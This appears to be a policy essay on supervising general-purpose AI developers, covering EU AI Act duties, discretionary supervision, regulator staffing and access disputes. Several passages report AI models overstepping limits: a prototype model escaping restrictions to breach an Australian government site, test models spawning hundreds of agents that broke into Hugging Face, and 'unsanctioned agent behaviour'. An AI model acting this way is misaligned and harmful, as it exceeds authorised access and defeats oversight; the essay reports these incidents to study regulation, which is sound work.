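# How supervision of general-purpose AI models could shape long-term risk management by developers and deployers

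## What supervision is and what would count as lasting change

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products. Public authorities have begun to supervise the companies that make these models. Officials collect reports, ask questions and test models, and since 2 August 2026 EU officials can also order changes and impose fines. Banks have long been supervised in this way, but the practice is new in AI. It is not yet clear whether supervision changes how AI companies handle risk over a period of years or mostly produces good behaviour while officials are looking. This section defines the terms needed to study that question, mostly using EU law, and describes what an answer would look like.

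### From developer to hospital

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act. A "provider", or developer in plainer terms, is the company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI product on a model, usually another company's. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer or a hospital. Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products that depend on them.

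In practice, officials classify models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A model that took more than 10²⁵ is legally presumed to pose systemic risk as well. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

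In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it takes on extra duties to test the model, report incidents and keep the model secure. A health-software firm pays for access, trains the model a little further on clinical notes, and sells hospitals a tool that condenses a patient's record into one page. The firm, a downstream provider, would acquire a model developer's duties only if its extra training used more than a third of the original computation, here more than 10²⁵ operations, which is far more than such a firm would attempt. A hospital buys the tool and so becomes a deployer. The tool then leaves a patient's penicillin allergy off the page, and a doctor prescribes penicillin.

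No one in this chain has all the information. The developer knows what went into the model and how it performed in tests, the software firm knows what it changed, and only the hospital sees the patient. The developer must give the firm documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, but what the hospital learns depends largely on what the firm passes on. If the patient is seriously harmed, the event fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. It probably does not involve systemic risk, because leaving out an allergy has little to do with advanced capabilities. A model able to break into the networks of several hundred hospitals would pose a systemic risk.

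### Supervision and its alternatives

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision by two elements taken from bank oversight. ("Frontier" developers are those with the most capable models.) First, officials can obtain non-public information without first opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level. Second, they have discretion over how to respond to what they learn, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch.

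Governments have other ways to control the developer in the hospital example. With a fixed rule, legislators decide in advance what every developer must do, such as run a particular test for hacking ability and publish the score, and officials check only whether the developer did it. If the test misses the dangerous part of the ability, the developer has still complied. Under licensing, an authority makes a single decision about whether the developer may release the model. Under liability, a court decides who pays, but only after someone suffers harm. This deters a developer only to the extent that it expects victims to trace the harm back to it and expects to be solvent when they do. Both are doubtful for the largest harms.

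These categories are harder to separate in legislation than in theory. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early survey of the options, treats enforcement by a supervisory authority and licensing as separate approaches. Wills, however, would ban activities such as training very large models unless the developer submits to supervision, and would let supervisors revoke licences in extreme cases, which is a form of licensing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) pairs broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure", with close oversight, and raises the possibility of regulators who work permanently in developers' offices. In all these versions of supervision, officials keep learning about a company and can act on what they learn before anyone suffers harm. The main argument for giving them that discretion is that nobody yet knows much about which detailed rules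 to write.

Only some of the bodies that now watch AI developers are supervisors in this full sense. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts its staff at 145, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law. New York's law places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Two national institutes test models but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, according to *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (Society for Computers & Law), and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before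 release under voluntary agreements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Australia's government proposed its own regulator on 10 November 2026.

The Australian plan is still an announcement. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for companies: maintain security controls through development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as standards change. The government has not settled which companies the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when it would start. According to the law firm's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee has since recommended placing evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", which is very close to what Wills describes. The government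 has also accepted advice to consider criminal-law reform. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the advice's suggestions include an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct, so Australia may combine supervision with liability after harm.

### Why one check at release is not enough

The Australian proposal grew out of an incident that happened too early for a check at release to catch. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got round its restrictions and broke into a part of a government health-statistics site that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. Developers also use models internally before selling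 them, and Wills counts the ability to see this use among the main attractions of supervision. It is unclear from the definitions in EU law how far the law covers models at this stage. The definitions exclude models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, but a developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold.

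Models also change after release. A developer may train a model further or loosen a safeguard that annoys customers, and the test results from launch then no longer describe the current model. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the House of Commons committee wants any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment. The EU guidelines, as PPC Land quotes them, require developers to "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks".

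How dangerous a model is depends as much on its tools as on its training. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with a web browser, passwords and permission to run code. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 autonomous agents, which together broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become noisier at each step from a model to a whole system to several agents. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research added that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings. So even a careful release test is weak evidence about what a model will do a year later with different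 tools.

New uses can raise the risk even when nobody has changed the model. In the hypothetical hospital, nurses might start to rely on the one-page summary to decide whom to discharge first. Neither the developer nor the software firm tested for that use.

More frequent checks would help with some of this. In an essay on intensive regulation of AI companies, Bennett argues that the industry is too fast and complex for periodic inspections and standard reports to be enough, and that regulators need continuous attention to individual companies. That seems right for the training-stage incidents, which a yearly visit would probably miss too.

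### Four signs of lasting change

A change in risk practice is lasting if it continues after the scrutiny that prompted it has eased. In symbolic compliance, by contrast, a company adopts the documents or offices that a rule requires but keeps making the same decisions. By this definition, nobody can observe lasting change while the scrutiny continues, and the EU's power to fine model developers is four months old. For now, one can only say what to look for, and an outsider with enough access could check four things.

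The first is money and staff for risk work, including the computing time that a company sets aside for safety tests. A change counts as lasting if this effort keeps pace with the company's growth even in years when no official is asking about it. Appointing a head of safety or publishing a safety framework (a written policy for assessing severe risks and choosing safeguards) is a one-off act. A developer that releases twice as many models with the same number of evaluators has halved the effort per model. Spending is an imperfect sign, since a large team may only write reports.

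That is why it matters who can delay or stop a release. *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the inquiry the company had added monitoring after the June breach that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in ways it should not. This gives staff real authority, at least over training, though OpenAI described it to an inquiry that was examining the company's own failure. A record of runs stopped and launches postponed over several years, and of what happened to the careers of the people who stopped them, would be better evidence of lasting change than a policy clause granting the power to stop, which a company adopts once. Developers assured the UK committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company applies its own threshold and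 judges for itself whether it has met it.

Another sign of lasting change is that a company keeps a safeguard even when it hurts its business. Companies will keep a harmless safeguard with or without a supervisor, so its survival in calm periods is not evidence that supervision worked. The better tests come when a rival releases a comparable model without the safeguard, or when the safeguard slows a product that customers want. Former employees described commercial pressures of this sort to the UK committee. Signing a pledge, by contrast, is a one-off act. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the accord six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 carries no penalties and does not oblige them to publish audit results. The signatures may mean a good deal, but that will become clear only when keeping the pledge starts to hurt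 the companies' business.

The last sign of lasting change is fewer or less severe incidents, which the other changes are meant to bring about. A published incident report or an apology does not count toward it. This sign is also the hardest to measure. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, told journalists in November 2026 that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. ECO reports that officials learned of some cases from the press. The count may therefore rise or fall only because reporting has improved or worsened. Use of AI is also growing, so the number of incidents per unit of use is a better measure than the total.

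Even a perfect count of the rarest and worst incidents would be weak evidence of whether supervision worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's practices carry a 5% chance of catastrophe each year and that supervision halves it to 2.5%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 0.95⁴, about 81%, if supervision did nothing, and 0.975⁴, about 90%, if it worked. Four such years would be only about 1.1 times as likely if supervision worked as if it did nothing. Assessments of long-term risk therefore have to rely mostly on evidence about staffing, authority and safeguards under pressure, with smaller incidents and near misses as a partial check.

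### The attribution problem

Supervision may not be the cause of a lasting change. A company may change a practice because of a law, an incident, or commercial pressure from customers, investors or rivals. The growth of outside testing in 2026 has several possible causes. By late September OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that they were expanding their work with independent evaluators, and NPR described those decisions as coming in the wake of the summer's incidents. But on 29 August the AI Office had sent developers its first formal requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluation as one of the subjects. The White House accord, which included a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator, came at the end of September. Buyers may also have had an influence, since a security executive told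 CPO Magazine that voluntary frameworks "gain teeth" once customers, insurers and auditors start to expect them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had publicly called for independent audits around the time of a US executive order in early June, which was before any of these incidents became public.

When several possible causes occur within weeks of each other, timing cannot show which one produced a change. It would help to know whether companies changed only the practices that officials asked about and left related ones alone. Internal documents might also show who argued for the change and why. Comparing supervised companies with unsupervised ones would be better still, but a handful of developers sell much the same models everywhere, so it is hard to find companies that supervision has not affected.

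One event can also produce both a new practice and a new supervisor, which makes it easy to credit the supervisor with the practice by mistake. The June breach led OpenAI to add its monitoring and led Australia to propose its regulator. OpenAI described the monitoring in October, and the government announced the regulator in November. If a later study found good monitoring at OpenAI under an Australian regulator and credited the regulator with introducing it, the study would be wrong, because the monitoring came first. The regulator could still deserve credit for keeping the monitoring in place if OpenAI would otherwise have dropped it.

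## Why give supervisors discretion, and what they need to use it well

Suppose a regulator wants OpenAI to keep the monitoring of training runs it added after one of its models broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The regulator could write a rule requiring this monitoring and check once a year that the system is running. Or it could let officials read the alerts, ask why staff allowed a particular run to continue, and judge whether the answer is good enough. The rule would cost less to enforce, and OpenAI would know in advance what it requires. But officials would be more likely to notice if the system was running and nobody acted on its alerts. Wills argues that for the most capable AI models, governments should rely on officials' judgment, at least until experience shows which rules work.

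### Wills's argument

Under Wills's scheme, developers would send officials regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and officials would follow up on anything that worried them. They would start gently, using what they learned from several developers to pass on good practices and bring the weakest company closer to the rest. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release or require changes to the model. They could also stagger releases, so that hospitals and power grid operators had time to prepare for a new capability before everyone could use it.

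Discretion lets supervisors change what they examine as the technology changes, without waiting for a new law. They can also encourage openness by overseeing a company more lightly if it volunteers bad news and much more closely if it hides it. This incentive may matter more for long-term risk management than any single order, because it also applies in years when nothing has gone wrong. But it works only if supervisors can tell whether a company is being open or just sending them a lot of documents.

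In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills recommends such powers only under three conditions: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. Wills concludes that the case of frontier AI developers meets all three.

The importance of the goal is easier to accept than the claim that only supervision can achieve it. Wills argues that rigid rules soon become outdated, that liability works badly for harm to society as a whole, and that companies' own safety commitments leave the decision to release a model with the company. These are good reasons not to rely on any one of these methods alone, but they do not show that a combination would fail. The industries Wills cites as precedents, such as aviation, nuclear power and drug safety,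 combine supervision with many detailed rules, so they are better evidence for adding supervision to other regulation than for replacing that regulation with supervision. Whether supervision can achieve the goal is a practical question about staff, access, independence and money that argument alone cannot settle.

The argument is also a little dated. In 2025 Wills could describe the most serious risks as speculative, and supervision appealed partly because it let governments learn first and hold back on strict requirements. The break-ins of 2026 strengthened the case for learning but weakened the case for holding back.

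### Full-time attention to one company

Bennett wants officials to watch each company continuously and to stay assigned to the same company, an approach modeled on bank supervision. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These teams read daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly internal reports, and met their counterparts at the bank from the board down. They looked mainly at how the bank identified and managed its risks, and examined the underlying data when a topic was especially important or an answer looked wrong.

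An AI supervisor following this pattern would start with the developer's own process for assessing risk and try to repeat any safety test with a surprising result. Bennett thinks officials should see whatever the company's safety team relies on, including logs of a model's outputs, its written reasoning, and versions of the model without the usual refusals, which testers use to find out what it can do. Officials would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. They also wouldn't need a permanent office at the company. US nuclear inspectors have offices at power plants because the dangers there are physical, but British bank supervisors mostly work from their own premises.

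Supervisors need to follow companies this closely mainly because companies learn to satisfy any check they can predict. A developer that receives the same questionnaire every year will get better at answering it. It is harder to prepare for an official who has followed the company for three years, remembers what its safety team promised, and can ask for any document. This kind of supervision is expensive, but few companies need it. Bennett counts three to six frontier developers in the United States. Supervising five developers at the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing level would take 75 to 100 supervisors.

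Bennett admits that the existence of such teams in banking and nuclear power does not prove they are worth having, since they may be the result of political reactions to disasters. We would need to measure whether bank supervision reduces risk. Bank supervisors can also argue from agreed measures of risk, which AI lacks. Bennett sees this lack as another reason to give officials flexibility, but it also makes it harder for them to show that a confident company is wrong.

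Close attention to individual companies can also miss dangers that arise between them. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that bank supervisors had made this mistake by studying each bank in isolation. Supervisors responded with stress tests and with examinations of one topic across several banks. Bennett considered the AI equivalent, trouble between different companies' agents, too speculative to plan for. The attack on Hugging Face involved only one developer's agents, but it showed how a failure at one AI company can damage another.

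### Principles first, rules later

Supervisors still need a standard to hold companies to. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and co-authors, places standards on a spectrum. At one end is a principle, such as "keep the trained model secure from theft". At the other is a rule that specifies who may access the model's files and how the company must record each use. A rule is more certain and easier to enforce, but it can quickly become outdated and encourages companies to tick boxes. A principle adapts better to change but costs more to enforce, because somebody has to judge each case.

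"From Principles to Rules" recommends that legislators begin mostly with principles, that regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and that governments urgently build up their regulators. Over time the regime should probably move toward rules, at a different pace for each requirement. For instance, a deadline for reporting incidents can be precise from the start, but it would be much harder to specify today exactly which safeguards are enough to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon.

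This advice is unusually useful because Schuett and co-authors list the assumptions behind it and concede that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. They assume that the technology's risks are changing and poorly understood, and that safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers are in the best position to improve those practices and can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires, but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Finally, they assume that regulators know less than the companies but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

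The case for giving a supervisor discretion is weaker when it has fewer experts. Judging whether a test was adequate takes a lot of knowledge, though less than designing a better one. A supervisor with too few experts will tend to approve whatever a developer presents. A crude rule, such as a minimum number of days for outside testers before each release, might then protect the public better than a principle that nobody on the supervisor's staff can apply.

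### Supervising the company instead of the model

A supervisor also needs to know whom to supervise. EU law starts with the model and the computation used to train it, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose starting with the company. Their example of a legal trigger is a company spending more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one.

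Part of their case is that training computation is becoming a poor guide to danger. California's SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That September OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the more computation it uses on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The operations are also difficult to count, because a legislator has to decide whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted halfway. Companies would have reasons to choose a counting method that kept them just below the threshold.

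A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks do not come from any one model. A developer might hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. A law about models would miss all of these. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

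Making officials responsible for companies rather than individual models matters for lasting change, because the signs of such change are mostly features of companies. Models come and go every few months, while safety budgets, the authority to stop a launch and the willingness to keep an expensive safeguard can persist or disappear across many releases. An official responsible for a company can compare this year's safety team with last year's and ask where people went, even if the company has released nothing, while an official who opens a new file for each model may never think to ask.

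A spending threshold would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply. It also needs accounting rules, and a company could try to move spending to an affiliate. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the list of leading companies changes much more slowly than the list of leading models, and that legislators can follow it more easily. They also mention a hybrid in which a model brings a company under the law but the duties cover all the company's risky activities. That looks like the safer design, because it would cover a low-spending company as long as its model met the threshold. Either version could be combined with light reporting or with the full supervision that Wills wants.

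### The costs of discretion

A company under discretionary supervision cannot know what officials will demand, and Wills accepts this as a drawback. Schuett and co-authors assume that frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty. That is probably true of companies with large legal departments, though a late demand could still disrupt a training run that took months to plan. Officials could help by publishing the advice they give to individual companies.

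But they often cannot publish it, because companies share sensitive information on the understanding that it will stay secret. Secrecy also makes it hard to hold the officials to account. If they are strict with one developer and lenient with another, outsiders may never find out. A court can review a fine, but it has little to review when an official has only made a suggestion over the phone. Wills acknowledges the tension with the rule of law and the danger of arbitrary or biased decisions. The proposed remedy is careful design and careful hiring, which is reasonable but requires a lot of trust in whoever does the hiring.

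The more familiar worry is capture, in which a regulator promotes the interests of the companies it oversees over those of the public. Sometimes officials hope for a well-paid job at the company, and sometimes they spend so much time with impressive people there that they come to share their views. Discretion makes both problems worse because it lets officials choose not to investigate. Bennett relays several countermeasures from banking and nuclear power. Supervisors can rotate to overseeing a different company at least every five years, wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised, examine one topic across several companies, and submit to review by another agency.

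Some of these measures work against other aims. Moving supervisors from one company to another loses the detailed knowledge that dedicated teams were meant to build. A long wait before officials may join a developer will deter the applicants a poorly paying agency most needs. In AI, the same small group of people moves between companies and governments. The EU's lead on AI safety, Simon Möller, came from Google, and another member of the unit had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on reporting by Politico. Without such people, the unit would know much less. An AI supervisor probably cannot be both expert and entirely separate from the industry, so outside review of its decisions probably matters more than whether its staff have industry ties.

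The word "capture" originally referred to regulators who protected established firms from competition, and supervision could have that effect even if officials are honest. Answering their questions takes up a much larger share of a small company's resources than a giant's. Ball and Ramakrishnan would set the threshold high enough to exempt start-ups, which would also save scarce officials for the companies that matter most. The burden would then fall on a company just passing $1 billion in spending and trying to catch up with much richer rivals. Wills adds that the scope of supervision tends to expand over time, so an exemption for small firms may not last.

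A supervisor that holds developers' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. Bennett therefore proposes that officials examine a model's inner workings at the company's offices, without taking a copy away.

### Staff in Brussels

When the EU's powers over model developers took effect in August 2026, reports of how many people would use them ranged from about 35 to 145, mostly because the reports counted different groups. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates the most capable models. tportal gives 37 for the same unit, one of six in the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Normal turnover could explain the differences between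 these three figures. The figure of 145 is for the whole Office. About half of those people work outside the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, which together have 71 staff according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these as staff for supervising general-purpose models, so the figure should be compared with the 36 people in the safety unit or the 71 in both units, rather than with the Office's 145. Reaching 160 would mean more than quadrupling the safety unit or slightly more than doubling the two units combined. It is not clear which Pour Demain had in mind. The Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units in 2027, which would bring them to about 111.

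Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the Office as adding 38 people, which would suggest faster growth. But Soares gives the same number for the existing safety staff, so the 38 may be existing staff misreported as recruits. The number could also come from a staffing plan in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of Commission slides. The Commission wanted 53 full-time posts for a new task, supervising certain finished AI products as well as models, and planned to fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to fill. If Associated Press meant these posts, the new staff would mostly work on the new task and add little to the supervision of models.

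Seventy-one people is close to enough to supervise five developers by the standard of the Federal Reserve's teams, but those people have much else to do. Mondaq reports that the Office's first formal requests about training data and copyright went to more than 30 companies.

Hiring has been slow as well. In autumn 2025 the whole Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The following August it had about 145, still about 15 short of that target. Its job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens, and some take other jobs during the months they wait for a decision. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu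 Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecoms policy but, as tportal notes, no direct experience in AI safety.

The Office is also part of the Commission, which wants Europe to catch up in AI and has to deal with an American government that resents EU fines. Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis* quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, on the risk that Washington will treat enforcement as an attack on American business. A supervisor in this position could be lenient with a developer for trade reasons. In the slides circulated by the Council of the EU, the Commission argues that it already enforces competition law without a separate agency, and that the independence requirements for national authorities do not apply to the AI Office. The argument has some force, because the Commission has fined large American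 companies before. Reformers still want an independent enforcement agency, but even they plan it for the EU's 2028–2034 budget period.

### Money and independence in Washington

The US government's testing centre is in a much weaker position. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

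The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that are awkward for the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre attention and money. The evidence for the arrangement is thin, and nobody has shown that it has altered a finding.

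The halt in publication is the more serious of the two. A tester that cannot compel a company to act can still influence it by telling customers, rivals and legislators what it found. Once it stops publishing, it loses most of that influence, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is testing discreetly or hardly testing at all. Private evaluators are not a substitute, since developers can limit their access or stop using them.

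### Access by invitation in London

The UK's AI Security Institute has much of what the other two lack. In August 2025 it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It can pay more than the usual civil-service salary and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. But it has no legal right to test anything. For some time this hardly mattered, because developers usually let it test their models before release.

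According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out of such testing. Similar American organisations did get access. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites a Politico article. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

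On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models after all. Narayan credited talks with the US government and a summit hosted by the King, and warned that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. It is therefore uncertain how much access the institute has regained to the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

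The interruption was short, but it came at a bad time, soon after the institute had published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5. Without early access to Mythos 5.1, the institute could not check before release whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. Repeated checks like this are how an outsider would find out whether a change had lasted. None of the reports suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its findings, and American policy is the likelier explanation. Still, anyone who tests by invitation has to consider whether a critical report will affect their chances of being invited again.

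A legal right of access would have helped. The AI Office can demand access to a model and seek a fine if the developer refuses, so a White House request to withhold a model from Brussels would have left OpenAI and Anthropic with conflicting demands from two governments. In London they faced no such conflict and could comply with the American request. But the developers are American, and in June Washington used export restrictions to temporarily bar foreign users from two Anthropic models. A developer facing conflicting demands could also keep a model out of Europe altogether, because the EU's duties apply only to models on its market. The EU's right of access is therefore weakest for models that companies aren't trying to sell widely in Europe, such as Mythos 5.1, which only a few approved partners can use and which may be among the most dangerous.

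## The duties developers must keep meeting

Most of what officials know about an AI developer comes from documents that the developer has to write. EU law and two American state laws specify what these documents must contain and when the developer must revise them. Revision deadlines matter because a company can write a good risk policy for a launch and then forget it. A duty that recurs every six months is harder to forget, though a company may be able to meet it by changing the date on an old report.

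### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models of every size, with some exemptions for open-source ones. The developer must keep technical documentation up to date and show it to the AI Office on request, inform downstream providers about the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its hardware secure.

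The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies details that Article 55 leaves out, such as how often a developer must repeat its tests and how many days it has to report a death. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Transparency chapter covers the documentation duties in Article 53. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three measures in that chapter: keeping the documentation current, providing the relevant information, and protecting its quality and integrity. A second chapter covers copyright. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, explains how to comply with Article 55.

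Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey the Act either way. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other developers must show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. The Act still requires Meta to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Meta has not committed to a number of days.

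### Deciding whether a model is safe enough

The chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to start by writing a safety framework. For each major risk, the framework normally defines tiers of measurable capability and describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be above the model's current capability. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

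Before each release, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others. It then tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be.

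Suppose a framework's second cyber tier covers models that can break into a practice company network without human help, and a new model succeeds in three attempts out of ten. The developer must judge whether the model has reached the tier, how much better it would do with an attacker's tools, and whether its safeguards would stop a determined customer. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and safeguards that fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or cancel it, and assess the model again before going ahead.

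The developer also decides what "acceptable" means, which the House of Commons committee objected to. Under the Code, signatories still set the threshold, but they must write it down before the decision, justify it, and show it to a supervisor. A developer can still loosen its criteria just before a launch, but it must record the change and the reason in a changelog that the AI Office will see.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. A developer is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Evaluators need enough time and computing power, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most tests. The exemption for failed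 searches could become important, because few organisations can do this work and every large developer wants to hire them.

The Code also covers how a company is organised. It suggests having a senior executive who monitors risk and does not run research or products. The board must check whether risk staff have enough people, money, information and computing power. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to the first sign of lasting change, which is effort that keeps pace with the company's growth. But the Code requires only "appropriate" resources and sets no minimum.

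### After the release

The developer explains its decision in a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report gives the reasons the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or the model gains new abilities or tools. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

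Between reports, the developer must monitor how people use the model. It must also give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, and must not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Researcher access could produce evidence about a model long after launch, when the developer has less reason to look for problems.

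The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the cause within 60 days of resolving it.

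### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), which has applied since January 2026, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change. With every new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outsiders took part. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law does not require the company to hire any.

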